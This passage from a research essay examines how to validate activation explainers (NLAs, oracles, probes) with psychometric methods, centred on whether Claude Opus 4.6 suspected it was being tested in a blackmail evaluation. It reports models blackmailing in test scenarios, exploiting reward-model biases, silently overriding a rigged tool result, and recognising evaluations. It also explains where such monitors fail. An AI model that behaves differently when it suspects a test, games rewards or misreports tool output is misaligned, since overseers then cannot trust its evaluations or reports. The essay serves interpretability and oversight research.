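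But mixing may not be dependable. When Szablewski and colleagues compared oracle accuracy with and without unrelated data in eight pairs of models, mixing lowered it in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Unlike most earlier studies, they also adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Accuracy still varied widely with the training method. It averaged 41.1 percent for models trained directly on the quirk, but 16.3 percent for models of a different architecture that learned it by imitating their outputs. It was 10.8 percent when the researchers inserted the quirk into less than 2.5 percent of a model's original preference data, which is closer to how an unintended quirk might arise. Retraining the cake models on the same data in a different order changed little, so the differences probably aren't random.

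The models in this study have only about a billion parameters, and their quirks are harmless. The low scores may be the correct result. The researchers matched how often the models showed a quirk when its subject came up, but had the oracle read activations from prompts on unrelated subjects. If a model's preference for Italian food is active only when the prompt is about food, the oracle has nothing to find in activations from a bedtime story. High accuracy on such prompts may instead reflect the artificial trace. Running the oracle on the same models with prompts about food would show whether it had missed the preference or the preference had been inactive.

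Among known-answer tests, the objection is most serious for those that give the explainer differences between a fine-tuned model and its original, as in Karvonen and colleagues' misalignment audit. It is weaker for the encoded instructions, because fine-tuning taught the model to follow them but each instruction arrived in the prompt. The tests of author attributes, hint influence, silent fabrication and injected concepts involve no fine-tuning of the target. Injected concepts can still be artificially strong, however, because in Bazzani and Mossing's standard test the added vector is as long as a typical activation at that layer.

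*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model with planted suspicion, the closest counterpart to the suspicion reported in the blackmail case. The experimenters used an oracle to read the model's activations at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its depth. One such model can't show whether an oracle detects suspicion or the marks of a particular training method. Distinguishing the two would take several models with equally strong suspicion, each trained in a different way, and models trained by each method without the suspicion.

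## Comparing several methods on several properties at once

Nobody planted anything in the blackmail case, so auditors have no known answer to compare with the NLA's phrase about a constructed scenario. They can still ask an activation oracle about the same transcript, or train a probe for suspicion. Agreement between the methods would be convergent evidence, but only to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed how to check for shared mistakes by measuring at least two properties with at least two methods and examining all the correlations together.

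Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a property, and validity is agreement between very different ways. Agreement between two samples from one NLA is at the reliability end, while agreement between an NLA reading and a search of the target's training data is near the validity end. Agreement between an oracle and an NLA is somewhere in between.

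### The matrix and its criteria

The matrix below is an invented example. Researchers score a set of transcripts for two properties of the target's internal state: how strongly it suspects it is being tested, and how angry it thinks the user is. They use an oracle, an NLA and two probes, one for each property. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, and the others are correlations across transcripts.

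| | Oracle: suspicion | Oracle: anger | NLA: suspicion | NLA: anger | Probe: suspicion | Probe: anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: suspicion | (0.66) | | | | | |
| Oracle: anger | 0.30 | (0.66) | | | | |
| NLA: suspicion | 0.51 | 0.15 | (0.66) | | | |
| NLA: anger | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.30 | (0.66) | | |
| Probe: suspicion | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | (0.64) | |
| Probe: anger | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | (0.64) |

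Campbell and Fiske call the values for a single method a monomethod block and the values for a pair of methods a heteromethod block. Each block has two kinds of entry:

| Entry | What it compares | Values here |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagonal | Same property, same method | 0.66, 0.64 |
| Heterotrait-monomethod | Different properties, same method | 0.30, 0 |
| Validity diagonal | Same property, different methods | 0.51, 0.48 |
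| Heterotrait-heteromethod | Different properties, different methods | 0.15, 0 |

They proposed four criteria:

1. Values on the validity diagonal should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is the convergent evidence.
2. Each of them should exceed the correlations in its row and column between different properties measured by different methods.
3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different properties measured by the same method.
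4. The properties should show the same pattern of correlations with one another in every block.

The last three criteria provide discriminant evidence. The invented matrix meets the first three criteria but can't be tested on the fourth, because with two properties each method gives only one correlation between them, which is too few to form a pattern. With more properties, researchers can list the correlations for each method and measure how closely the lists match. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an index of this match and adds formal significance tests for the criteria.

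Real measurements often fail this comparison. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's character. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children had probably rated their general impression of each classmate. This problem was not visible in the ratings' reliabilities, which were between 0.74 and 0.89 for the four traits shown.

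### How shared error raises agreement

The invented correlations follow from a standard model, which Eid, in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, describes along with its weaknesses. It splits the score for property $i$ by method $k$ into three parts:

$$X_{ik} = \lambda_{ik} T_i + \gamma_{ik} M_k + E_{ik}$$

Here $T_i$ is the property (the trait), $M_k$ is a factor that affects every score from method $k$, and $E_{ik}$ is random error. The loadings $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ give the strength of each influence. If all scores and factors have a variance of 1, and traits are unrelated to methods, two different scores correlate at:

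$$r(X_{ik}, X_{jl}) = \lambda_{ik}\lambda_{jl}\,\phi_{ij} + \gamma_{ik}\gamma_{jl}\,\psi_{kl}$$

The correlation between the two traits is $\phi_{ij}$, which equals 1 when the traits are the same. The correlation between the two method factors is $\psi_{kl}$, which equals 1 when the methods are the same.

In the example, the oracle and the NLA each load 0.6 on the trait, so the trait accounts for $0.6^2$, or 36 percent, of the variance in each. Their method factors account for another 30 percent, a loading of $\sqrt{0.30}$, and the remaining 34 percent is noise. The two method factors correlate at 0.5. The probes load 0.8 on the trait and have no method factor. Suspicion and perceived anger are uncorrelated.

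| Scores compared | Trait part | Method part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and NLA, same property | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Either explainer and the probe, same property | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| One explainer, different properties | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Oracle and NLA, different properties | 0 | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Either explainer and the probe, different properties | 0 | 0 | 0 |

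The oracle therefore agrees more with the NLA than with the probe, although the probe is the better method. Shared error accounts for 0.15 of the 0.51, or 29 percent.

Adding a third method doesn't solve this problem if researchers measure only suspicion. If they assumed that the three methods share no error and calculated the loadings from the three correlations, they would get 0.71 for the oracle, 0.71 for the NLA and 0.67 for the probe. These loadings put the methods in the wrong order, and the researchers couldn't detect the mistake from those correlations alone.

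The second property does reveal it, because the oracle's suspicion scores correlate at 0.15 with the NLA's anger scores, although the properties are unrelated. Subtracting this from the two explainers' same-property correlation of 0.51 leaves 0.36, compared with 0.48 for the oracle and the probe.

The subtraction is this simple only when the properties are unrelated. If suspicion and perceived anger correlated at 0.4, the oracle–NLA correlation for different properties would be 0.36 × 0.4 + 0.15, or 0.29. With only these two methods, researchers could not tell how much of the 0.29 came from the correlation between the properties and how much from shared error. The probe would help because it shares no error with the oracle, so their correlation for different properties would be just 0.48 × 0.4, or 0.19.

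Campbell and Fiske found the same ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. A general factor accounted for an estimated 61 percent of the systematic variance. That factor could have been practical experience common to both subjects or skill at multiple-choice tests.

A more serious limitation for explainers is that the method factor covers only errors that affect several properties. Suppose the oracle's and the NLA's suspicion scores both rise whenever a scenario looks staged, but their anger scores don't change. This error would raise the 0.51 and leave the 0.15 unchanged, so it would look like agreement about suspicion. To detect it, researchers have to add how staged the text looks to the matrix as a separate property.

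### Factor models and their estimation problems

In practice, researchers have to estimate the loadings from the correlations. The most general approach, the correlated-trait–correlated-method model, estimates all trait and method loadings together with the correlations among traits and among methods. Marsh and colleagues call it the conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one, because estimation often fails to converge or gives impossible results such as negative variances. *Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* found estimation problems in 17 of 18 published matrices.

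In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey fitted the general model to 435 matrices, 255 from a survey of American schoolboys and 180 from simulations. The model produced a usable solution for 23 percent of them. Designs with three traits and three methods usually failed, even in simulations that matched the model's assumptions. Such designs have only nine scores from which to estimate six factors. Larger designs with large samples did better.

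An alternative, the correlated-uniqueness model, worked for 98 percent of the matrices. It has no method factors and lets the leftover parts of scores from the same method correlate. However, it assumes that different methods share no error. When Marsh and Bailey simulated methods with shared error, some of that error was included in the model's estimate of trait variance, which made convergence look stronger than it was. The bias was small in their simulations, but an oracle and an NLA built from the same target directly violate the assumption of no shared error.

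Eid's solution is to choose one method as the standard and split every other method's repeatable variance into a part that the standard predicts and a part that it doesn't. In the invented example, if the probe is the standard, it predicts 0.36/0.66, or 55 percent, of the oracle's repeatable variance. The other 45 percent is specific to the oracle but not necessarily error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA might read information that activations store nonlinearly, which a linear probe would miss.

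Marsh and colleagues measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, use these to estimate correlations free of random error, and apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the corrected matrix. This avoids separate method factors. For an oracle, the indicators could be differently worded questions about the same property. A small study of explainers would do better with this approach, or with the uncorrected matrix, than with the general model.

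### Which methods are independent

Methods can be more or less independent of each other. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a study in which clinical psychology students rated themselves and their teammates, and staff members then rated the students after seeing both sets of ratings. For assertiveness, staff ratings correlated with teammate ratings at 0.71, while teammate ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.46. Campbell and Fiske attributed the closer agreement partly to the staff having seen the teammates' ratings.

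Activation explainers can share a base model, training text and a judge. A shared base model is the hardest to avoid, because oracles and verbalizers usually start as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned an oracle from an NLA verbalizer, so agreement between those two would be closer to reliability than to validity.

Shared training text can produce agreement even when the models differ. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an oracle-style model to describe SAE features, starting with labels that GPT-4o mini had written, taken from Neuronpedia, a public library of such features. Later training gave the model a separate source of information by rewarding descriptions that led to text activating the feature. But if the model still agrees with a Neuronpedia label, that may be because it learned to imitate those labels. Similarly, any two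 NLAs whose training started with the same Claude-written summaries could agree because of that shared text.

A language-model judge is another shared component. In an example from Campbell and Fiske, observers who rated people's popularity and expansiveness in the same session produced scores that correlated at 0.84 in one setting and 0.73 in another. When the two traits were measured in separate tasks, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.32. A judge that reads one NLA description and scores suspicion, anger and artificiality in a single response could easily inflate the correlations between those scores in the same way.

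Scoring each property in a separate call should reduce this effect. As another safeguard, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had judges rate only models from other providers. By this rule, a Claude model should not grade the readings of a Claude NLA.

A probe avoids several of these problems because it outputs a number instead of text. But a probe and an oracle are not independent if both learned from the same labels, and if both read the same layer, both will miss what the target represents elsewhere. Asking the target whether the transcript is a test requires no access to activations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the target could draw new inferences from the whole transcript or answer dishonestly. The target's training data and its behavior in new situations are more independent of all the explainers, though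 they seldom provide a score for each transcript.

### Existing comparisons

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have filled in a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for activation explainers, and there are only separate pieces of evidence. Researchers have applied the design to what language models write. *EviDial* (2026) uses it for depression assessment, with nine symptoms and five protocols. Correlations averaged 0.74 for the same symptom across protocols and 0.31 for different symptoms within a protocol, though the paper warns that these figures don't confirm validity by themselves. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a similar matrix for evaluating models' abilities.

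Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether active sparse autoencoder features supported the NLAs' explanations. They report generally strong agreement, but found it hard to measure precisely because the NLAs' claims were often more specific than the features. The agreement therefore mostly concerns broad themes, which are also the easiest content to recover from the input text. For instance, a feature for fictional scenarios would fit the blackmail reading without showing that the target model suspected anything.

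The SAE and the NLA gave different results on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the general idea and sometimes the fictional Oxford study that had introduced it. Since the researchers had trained the model on this knowledge, the disagreement suggests that the SAE's features were incomplete, not that the NLA was wrong. But the NLA had started as a copy of the altered model, so it could have produced the study's name from its own weights rather than from the activations.

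Attribution graphs estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to check an NLA's account of a misreported tool result. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

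The graph supported the claim about the calculation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, before the tool ran. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended to both its own number and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. This is better evidence than thematic overlap because the graph estimates causal influence and could have shown that the tool's result had more influence. However, the NLA also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy, but the features for 91 and 92 are not evidence for or against that interpretation.

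Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, each with a different response language, the NLA's descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This is discriminant evidence from a single method, since a general tendency to mention foreign languages would have raised all the counts. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Training data is about as independent of an NLA as a source can be, but it explains where the behavior came from, not what a particular activation contained.

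*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared readings of the same activations by an NLA, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into probabilities for the next word. A language model split each reading into short concepts and graded whether another method's reading supported them. On a normalized scale, the overlap in several comparisons involving the oracle was only 9 to 25 percent above a baseline of mismatched readings. The paper concludes that the methods give largely different readings of the same activation.

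A small overlap between the methods' readings doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong. An activation holds many kinds of information, so one reading might describe the topic and another the user's tone. Both methods' readings evidently carried useful information in a test where a judge used them to identify the right account from a lineup. At the two layers tested, the NLAs closed 73 and 77 percent of the gap to perfect identification, and the oracle closed 60 and 47 percent. To find out whether the methods disagree about suspicion, researchers have to score suspicion in every reading, including those that don't mention it.

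**Consensus among labels.** Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) describe each of 16,384 SAE features in Gemma-2-9B. The software splits the descriptions into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings and computes a consensus score:

$$S = \frac{1}{3} \sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{2}\, W_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of models with a phrase in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the group's phrases. Each model's phrases share a total weight of 1. Suppose three models write two phrases each. All three mention missing information, two mention citations, and one mentions legal text. The groups contribute 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the score is 2.0/3, or 0.67.

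Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may agree because of shared biases, so they also score each description by how well it separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. Llama is the judge for two of the three scores and also writes one of the descriptions. When they classified features by these automatic scores alone, they identified only 10 percent of the features that a reference set marked as having no coherent pattern.

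DECODE deals with labels for features rather than readings of single activations, but its formula could also compare several explainers' readings. The comparison would need a baseline of readings from different activations, because explainers that describe every transcript as a conversation with an AI assistant would show high consensus without distinguishing one transcript from another.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) shows that an overall measure of agreement can mislead. It used two text-analysis methods to score several psychological traits in online posts. Within a post, the two methods' scores across traits correlated at 0.71 on average, but across posts, their scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06. One likely reason is that some traits score high in nearly every post and others low, which makes any two sets of scores look alike. Two explainers could similarly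 agree that most transcripts contain a lot about the topic and little about suspicion, but disagree about which transcripts contain suspicion.

### The smallest useful study

Campbell and Fiske's minimum is two properties and two methods. An oracle and an NLA are too closely related to be the only two methods, and a study of suspicion needs both a similar property and an unrelated one for comparison. The smallest useful design is therefore three by three:

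| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Target | Qwen3-8B, for which researchers have already built oracles and NLAs |
| Properties | Suspicion of a test, how staged the text looks, and how angry the user seems |
| Methods | An oracle, an NLA and linear probes |
| Transcripts | 200 from many different scenarios, in which the three properties vary as separately as possible |
| Probe training | Different texts from those in the study, with labels that neither explainer learned from |
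| Scoring | A separate call for each property, with a judge from another model family |
| Checks | Repeated readings for reliability, plus text-only and shuffled-activation controls |

The transcripts should include text that looks staged but gives the target no reason to suspect a test, and pairs that differ in only one property. For the suspicion probe, researchers could contrast prompts stating that the model is being tested with matched prompts that don't, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did to create a direction for test awareness.

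The study would produce nine scores per transcript and 36 correlations. Nine compare the same property across methods, nine compare different properties within a method, and 18 compare different properties across methods. With 200 independent transcripts, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.39 to 0.60. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.51 from 0.15, but distinguishing 0.51 from 0.48 would take roughly 3,000 transcripts. Researchers should therefore decide in advance to compare groups of correlations rather than rank methods by small differences.

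Ideally, each explainer's suspicion scores would correlate clearly better with the suspicion probe than with any method's scores for staging. If they correlate equally well with both, the readings support only the smaller claim about staging. If the explainers agree with each other but not with the probe, they may share an error, or the probe may miss something they detect. Tests with planted suspicion could help distinguish these explanations. Even the best result would separate suspicion only from the other two properties in the study, since no finite matrix can rule out every alternative.

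The methods might also not agree at all. Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons: neither method measures the property, one measures something else, or the property is not a single thing. If suspicion is not a single thing, each method may be detecting different traces of implausible details.

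## Changing the hidden state and watching whether the reading follows

Agreement between methods can't settle whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, because every method might respond to the same staged-looking text. Researchers can instead change something that should raise or lower the model's suspicion and test whether the readings move in the direction they predicted. They can do this without knowing how suspicious the model actually was. The predictions come from the network of expected relationships that Cronbach and Meehl described, so a failed prediction counts against either the explainer or the theory of what causes suspicion.

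The simplest design compares groups that should already differ, as when psychologists give a new anxiety test to people with and without an anxiety disorder. Such groups usually differ in other ways too, so changing one thing in the same case and taking readings before and after is more informative.

### The test-awareness study of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both designs. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if the grader judged that any of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test, rather than only describing the type of task. For example, "This is a safety evaluation context" counted, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. The grader had 97 percent agreement with two of the researchers on 186 descriptions, which checks the scoring but not whether the model suspected anything.

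The researchers compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with ordinary use of the model. In a control group of internal coding sessions, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4 percent), both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 percent on conversations from Claude.ai.

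With only 50 coding sessions, the 95 percent interval around the 4 percent rate is about 1 to 13 percent, so a rate of 6 percent on an evaluation isn't clearly above this control. The two flagged sessions also show that the measure responds to tests as a topic, even when the model has no particular reason to think it is being tested.

To steer the model, the researchers computed a vector at each layer by subtracting the activations for a matched control prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. While the model responded, they either added these vectors to its activations at every layer or subtracted them. They made the vectors one-tenth as long as the average activation at the middle layer, which generally left the responses coherent. Adding the vectors raised the rate of flagged transcripts, and subtracting them lowered it, on all six evaluations. These included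 MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam-style questions on which the model never mentioned a test.

They also reanalyzed transcripts from an earlier audit that had subtracted the vectors at increasing strength on nine alignment evaluations. On six of these, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested, so there was little to remove. On the other three, both the NLA measure and the model's open statements about testing fell steadily as the strength increased.

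Claude rewrote the user prompts in eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. One chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The flagged rate was the same or lower on all eleven. This is limited support, because evaluations with rates near zero had almost no room to fall, and several of the differences were within the noise. The researchers left the system prompts unchanged, so clues in them remained.

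### The blackmail test and the scale of the measure

The blackmail test was the only one of the 16 evaluations on which the model openly mentioned being tested in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and the only one on which the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the check for open statements did. Sparse sampling can't fully explain this, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no sign of awareness even in the descriptions of tokens right next to the statements.

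This failure deserves more weight than the paper gives it. A transcript in which the model writes that it suspects a test is the study's closest example of a case with a known answer, and the NLA missed the suspicion even at the most favorable positions. The suspicion may have been present at another layer or on only a few tokens. An auditor still can't treat the absence of readings that mention suspicion as evidence that a model believed a scenario was real.

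The researchers warn that the measure is relative. The rates can support a claim that suspicion is higher in one condition than another, as long as the researchers sample both in the same way. But a rate of 20 percent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time. The researchers call the rule of counting any one of 50 tokens arbitrary, and sampling more tokens would raise the rate without any change in the model.

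### Readings that follow the look of the text

Evaluations and real conversations differ in appearance as well as purpose, and the NLA could be responding to appearance. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) demonstrated this problem with linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova trained a standard probe to separate benchmark questions from casual chat requests, then tested it on chat requests rewritten as exam questions and on casual text taken from a benchmark. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four kinds of text.

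| Text | Flagged as evaluation by standard probe (%) | Flagged by probe trained on all four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Chat requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary chat requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The standard probe had learned to detect exam format. Rewriting chat requests in a formal academic tone, without the exam format, had almost no effect on the probe. The second probe looks much better, but its training and test examples came from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognize the sources. Otherwise, it is hard to explain how it could identify the opening line of a dialogue as part of an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) raises the same concern about surface cues and uses rewritten prompts to control for them.

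The realism edits don't remove this rival explanation, because they made a test less plausible and also made the prompts look less like benchmarks. Format is a less likely explanation for the destructive-coding test, which resembles an ordinary coding session. On SWE-bench, the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, and the grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. But the target could recognize a well-known problem without concluding that anyone was testing it, and the verbalizer, as a copy of the target, could recognize the problem by itself.

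Running the NLA on Devbunova's four kinds of text would be a useful start, but it wouldn't settle the question. A model that receives an ordinary request laid out as an exam question may well suspect a test, so a reading that reports suspicion would be correct. A better control would keep the format but give the model less reason to suspect a test, such as by having a teacher paste in the same exam questions and ask for help checking an answer key. Reports of suspicion should then fall if the readings follow the model's suspicion, but would barely change if they follow the format.

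The verbalizer could still recover the teacher's explanation from the activation and draw its own conclusion. To rule this out, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the target on made-up documents about a customer code, so that one copy learns that prompts with the code come from testers and the other learns that they come from paying customers. Both copies then process identical prompts, and an NLA trained on the original model describes their activations. Neither the text nor the NLA's own knowledge could explain a consistent difference between the readings. Reusing the NLA should be feasible, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that NLAs work on lightly fine-tuned copies of their original models, with a noticeable loss of reconstruction quality only for the largest of four models. The difference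 might still reflect a learned association between the code and testing rather than a belief.

### Readings that follow the injected vector

Steering avoids the problem of appearance because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers added vectors for "being tested" at every layer, and each addition remains in the running vector that the NLA reads, so the NLA may simply have described the added vectors.

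Blasi Núñez and colleagues show how easily this could happen. They recorded activations for single words, combined them as in the analogy "king − man + woman = queen", and used publicly released NLAs to describe the results. When they used the activations at the words themselves, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, depending on the model. The descriptions often named the two added words as well, but almost never the subtracted one. No model had produced these combined vectors while processing text. An NLA that follows vector arithmetic this closely would mention tests more often when researchers add a testing vector and less often when they subtract it, even if the target's suspicion stayed the same. Bazzani and Mossing provide similar evidence, having injected concepts at an early layer and recovered them at later ones.

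A simple control would separate the two explanations. Researchers could record activations from an unsteered run, add the steering vector to the recordings, and have the NLA describe them. The target never computes with these altered activations, so its suspicion can't have changed. If the NLA mentions tests as often as it did after real steering, the steering result is not evidence that the readings track suspicion. Researchers could also steer the target only while it reads the prompt and take readings from the response, although attention could carry part of the vector forward.

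Researchers also need evidence from outside the explainer that the steering changed the target. Psychologists call this a manipulation check. The fall in open statements about testing on three evaluations is one such check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides another in other models, reporting that steering Olmo3 and Qwen3 models toward the evaluation side made them mention being tested more, by an amount that varied with the model. But a vector that only made words about testing more likely could have the same effect.

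### A model that marks when it recognizes a test

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a sign of recognition that doesn't depend on such words. Qwen3.5-27B was trained on invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers with the symbol when a system prompt told the model that it belonged to this family.

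| Condition | MMLU (exam questions) | HarmBench (harmful requests) | WildChat (user conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement about testing | 99.7 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Told that it is being evaluated | 99.9 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Told that this is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Steered toward evaluation | 99.9 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Steered toward deployment | 90.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The symbol responds to both kinds of manipulation. The experimenters then tried to predict whether the symbol would appear, using activations from before the model wrote its answer. They scored each method by how well it ranked the prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the position just before the model began to reason, the best probe had a median score of 0.66 across four benchmarks, and the best way of questioning an activation oracle had a median of 0.63. The direction used for steering in the table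 scored 0.49.

So a direction can push a model's behavior in the predicted way and still be useless for telling which prompts produced that behavior naturally. Even if the vectors in the Opus 4.6 steering experiment did change the model's suspicion, the NLA's response to them is therefore weak evidence that it detects suspicion that arises without steering.

The experiment did not include an NLA, and the symbol is an imperfect label. It mostly follows exam-like cues, and in scenarios of the same general kind as the blackmail test, it appeared in less than 1 percent of answers even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. The model may also have treated "this is not an evaluation" as an instruction to leave the symbol out. Still, running an NLA on this model would show whether the NLA's readings can not only separate groups of prompts but also rank individual ones.

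### Editing a description and steering with the difference

An NLA allows another kind of experiment because its reconstructor turns text into activations. Researchers take the verbalizer's description of an activation, change some words, and reconstruct both versions. The difference between the two reconstructions is a vector that represents the edit, and they add it to the original activation $h$:

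$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At 0.5, it is half as long.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on a couplet whose opening line ends in "grab it". Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In that description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered the model at the line break alone. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

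They also tried replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 when they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning.

Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector could have made the model more likely to write "mouse" without changing any plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. At the last character of the formula's closing tag, the NLA described even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized", averaged the vectors over five descriptions and steered at that token. Odd answers became more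 common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The model's tendency to give even numbers depends on the size of the reward, and the researchers found that it did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran a larger test with an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B. When solving math problems, this model often writes "Wait" and checks its work. Vitenko took the NLA's descriptions at paragraph breaks and replaced the last part, which predicts the coming text, with one of two fixed passages. One predicted another step in the solution, and the other predicted "Wait, let me double-check that." The table gives the percentage of next paragraphs that began by expressing doubt after steering once at strength 0.25.

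| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 96.5 |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1 | 96.7 |
| Edit predicting a further step | 6.5 | 74.2 |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5 | 94.1 |

Each edit had its intended effect wherever an effect was possible, and the random vector did not. At higher strengths, however, even the control edits suppressed doubt.

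### What successful steering shows

These results show that the reconstructor can translate a phrase into a direction that the target responds to, but this may have little to do with whether the verbalizer described the activation correctly. The reconstructor could presumably turn "even numbers are penalized" into a useful vector whatever the original activation held. Šekrst and Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that Opus 4.6 may respond to such a vector as it would to a prompt with the same content. The change in its behavior would then not show what the original activation held.

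Vitenko's study illustrates how separate the two questions are, since the method worked even though one description quoted a sentence that the model had never written. The wording of the replacement passage mattered more than which solutions the descriptions came from. Five paraphrases of the passage predicting a further step gave directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.75, where 1 means identical.

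A failed edit is also hard to interpret. Vitenko averaged the edits from 35 paragraph breaks into two directions, one for the passage predicting doubt and one for the passage predicting a further step, and applied each throughout whole solutions. The doubt direction produced no detectable increase in doubt, but reversing the further-step direction nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs per solution, from 28.7 to 53.2 at the lowest strength. The two directions were almost unrelated, although the passages predict opposite behavior. One possible reason is that all 35 breaks came just before the model expressed doubt, so the activations may already have held most of what the doubt edit would add.

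The obvious control is to leave out the verbalizer. Researchers would write "even numbers are rewarded" and "even numbers are penalized" themselves, reconstruct an activation from each, and steer with the difference. Vitenko names this experiment as future work. If handwritten text steers just as well, the success of the edit doesn't support the reading. A second control would edit descriptions of unrelated activations in the same way.

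A more demanding test in the blackmail scenario would compare transcripts where the NLA's descriptions mention suspicion with transcripts where they don't. Researchers would edit the suspicion out of the first group's descriptions, apply the resulting vector at the same strength to both groups, and count how often the model blackmails Kyle. If the descriptions are right, removing suspicion should change the model's behavior mainly in the first group. An equal change in both groups would show that the vector affects blackmail, but not that the NLA detects when the model is suspicious.

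## What a good reconstruction score does and does not show

Every NLA comes with a measure of its own quality, the fraction of variance explained (FVE). The Claude NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8, which is informative but doesn't show that most of their statements are correct.

### The case for reconstruction

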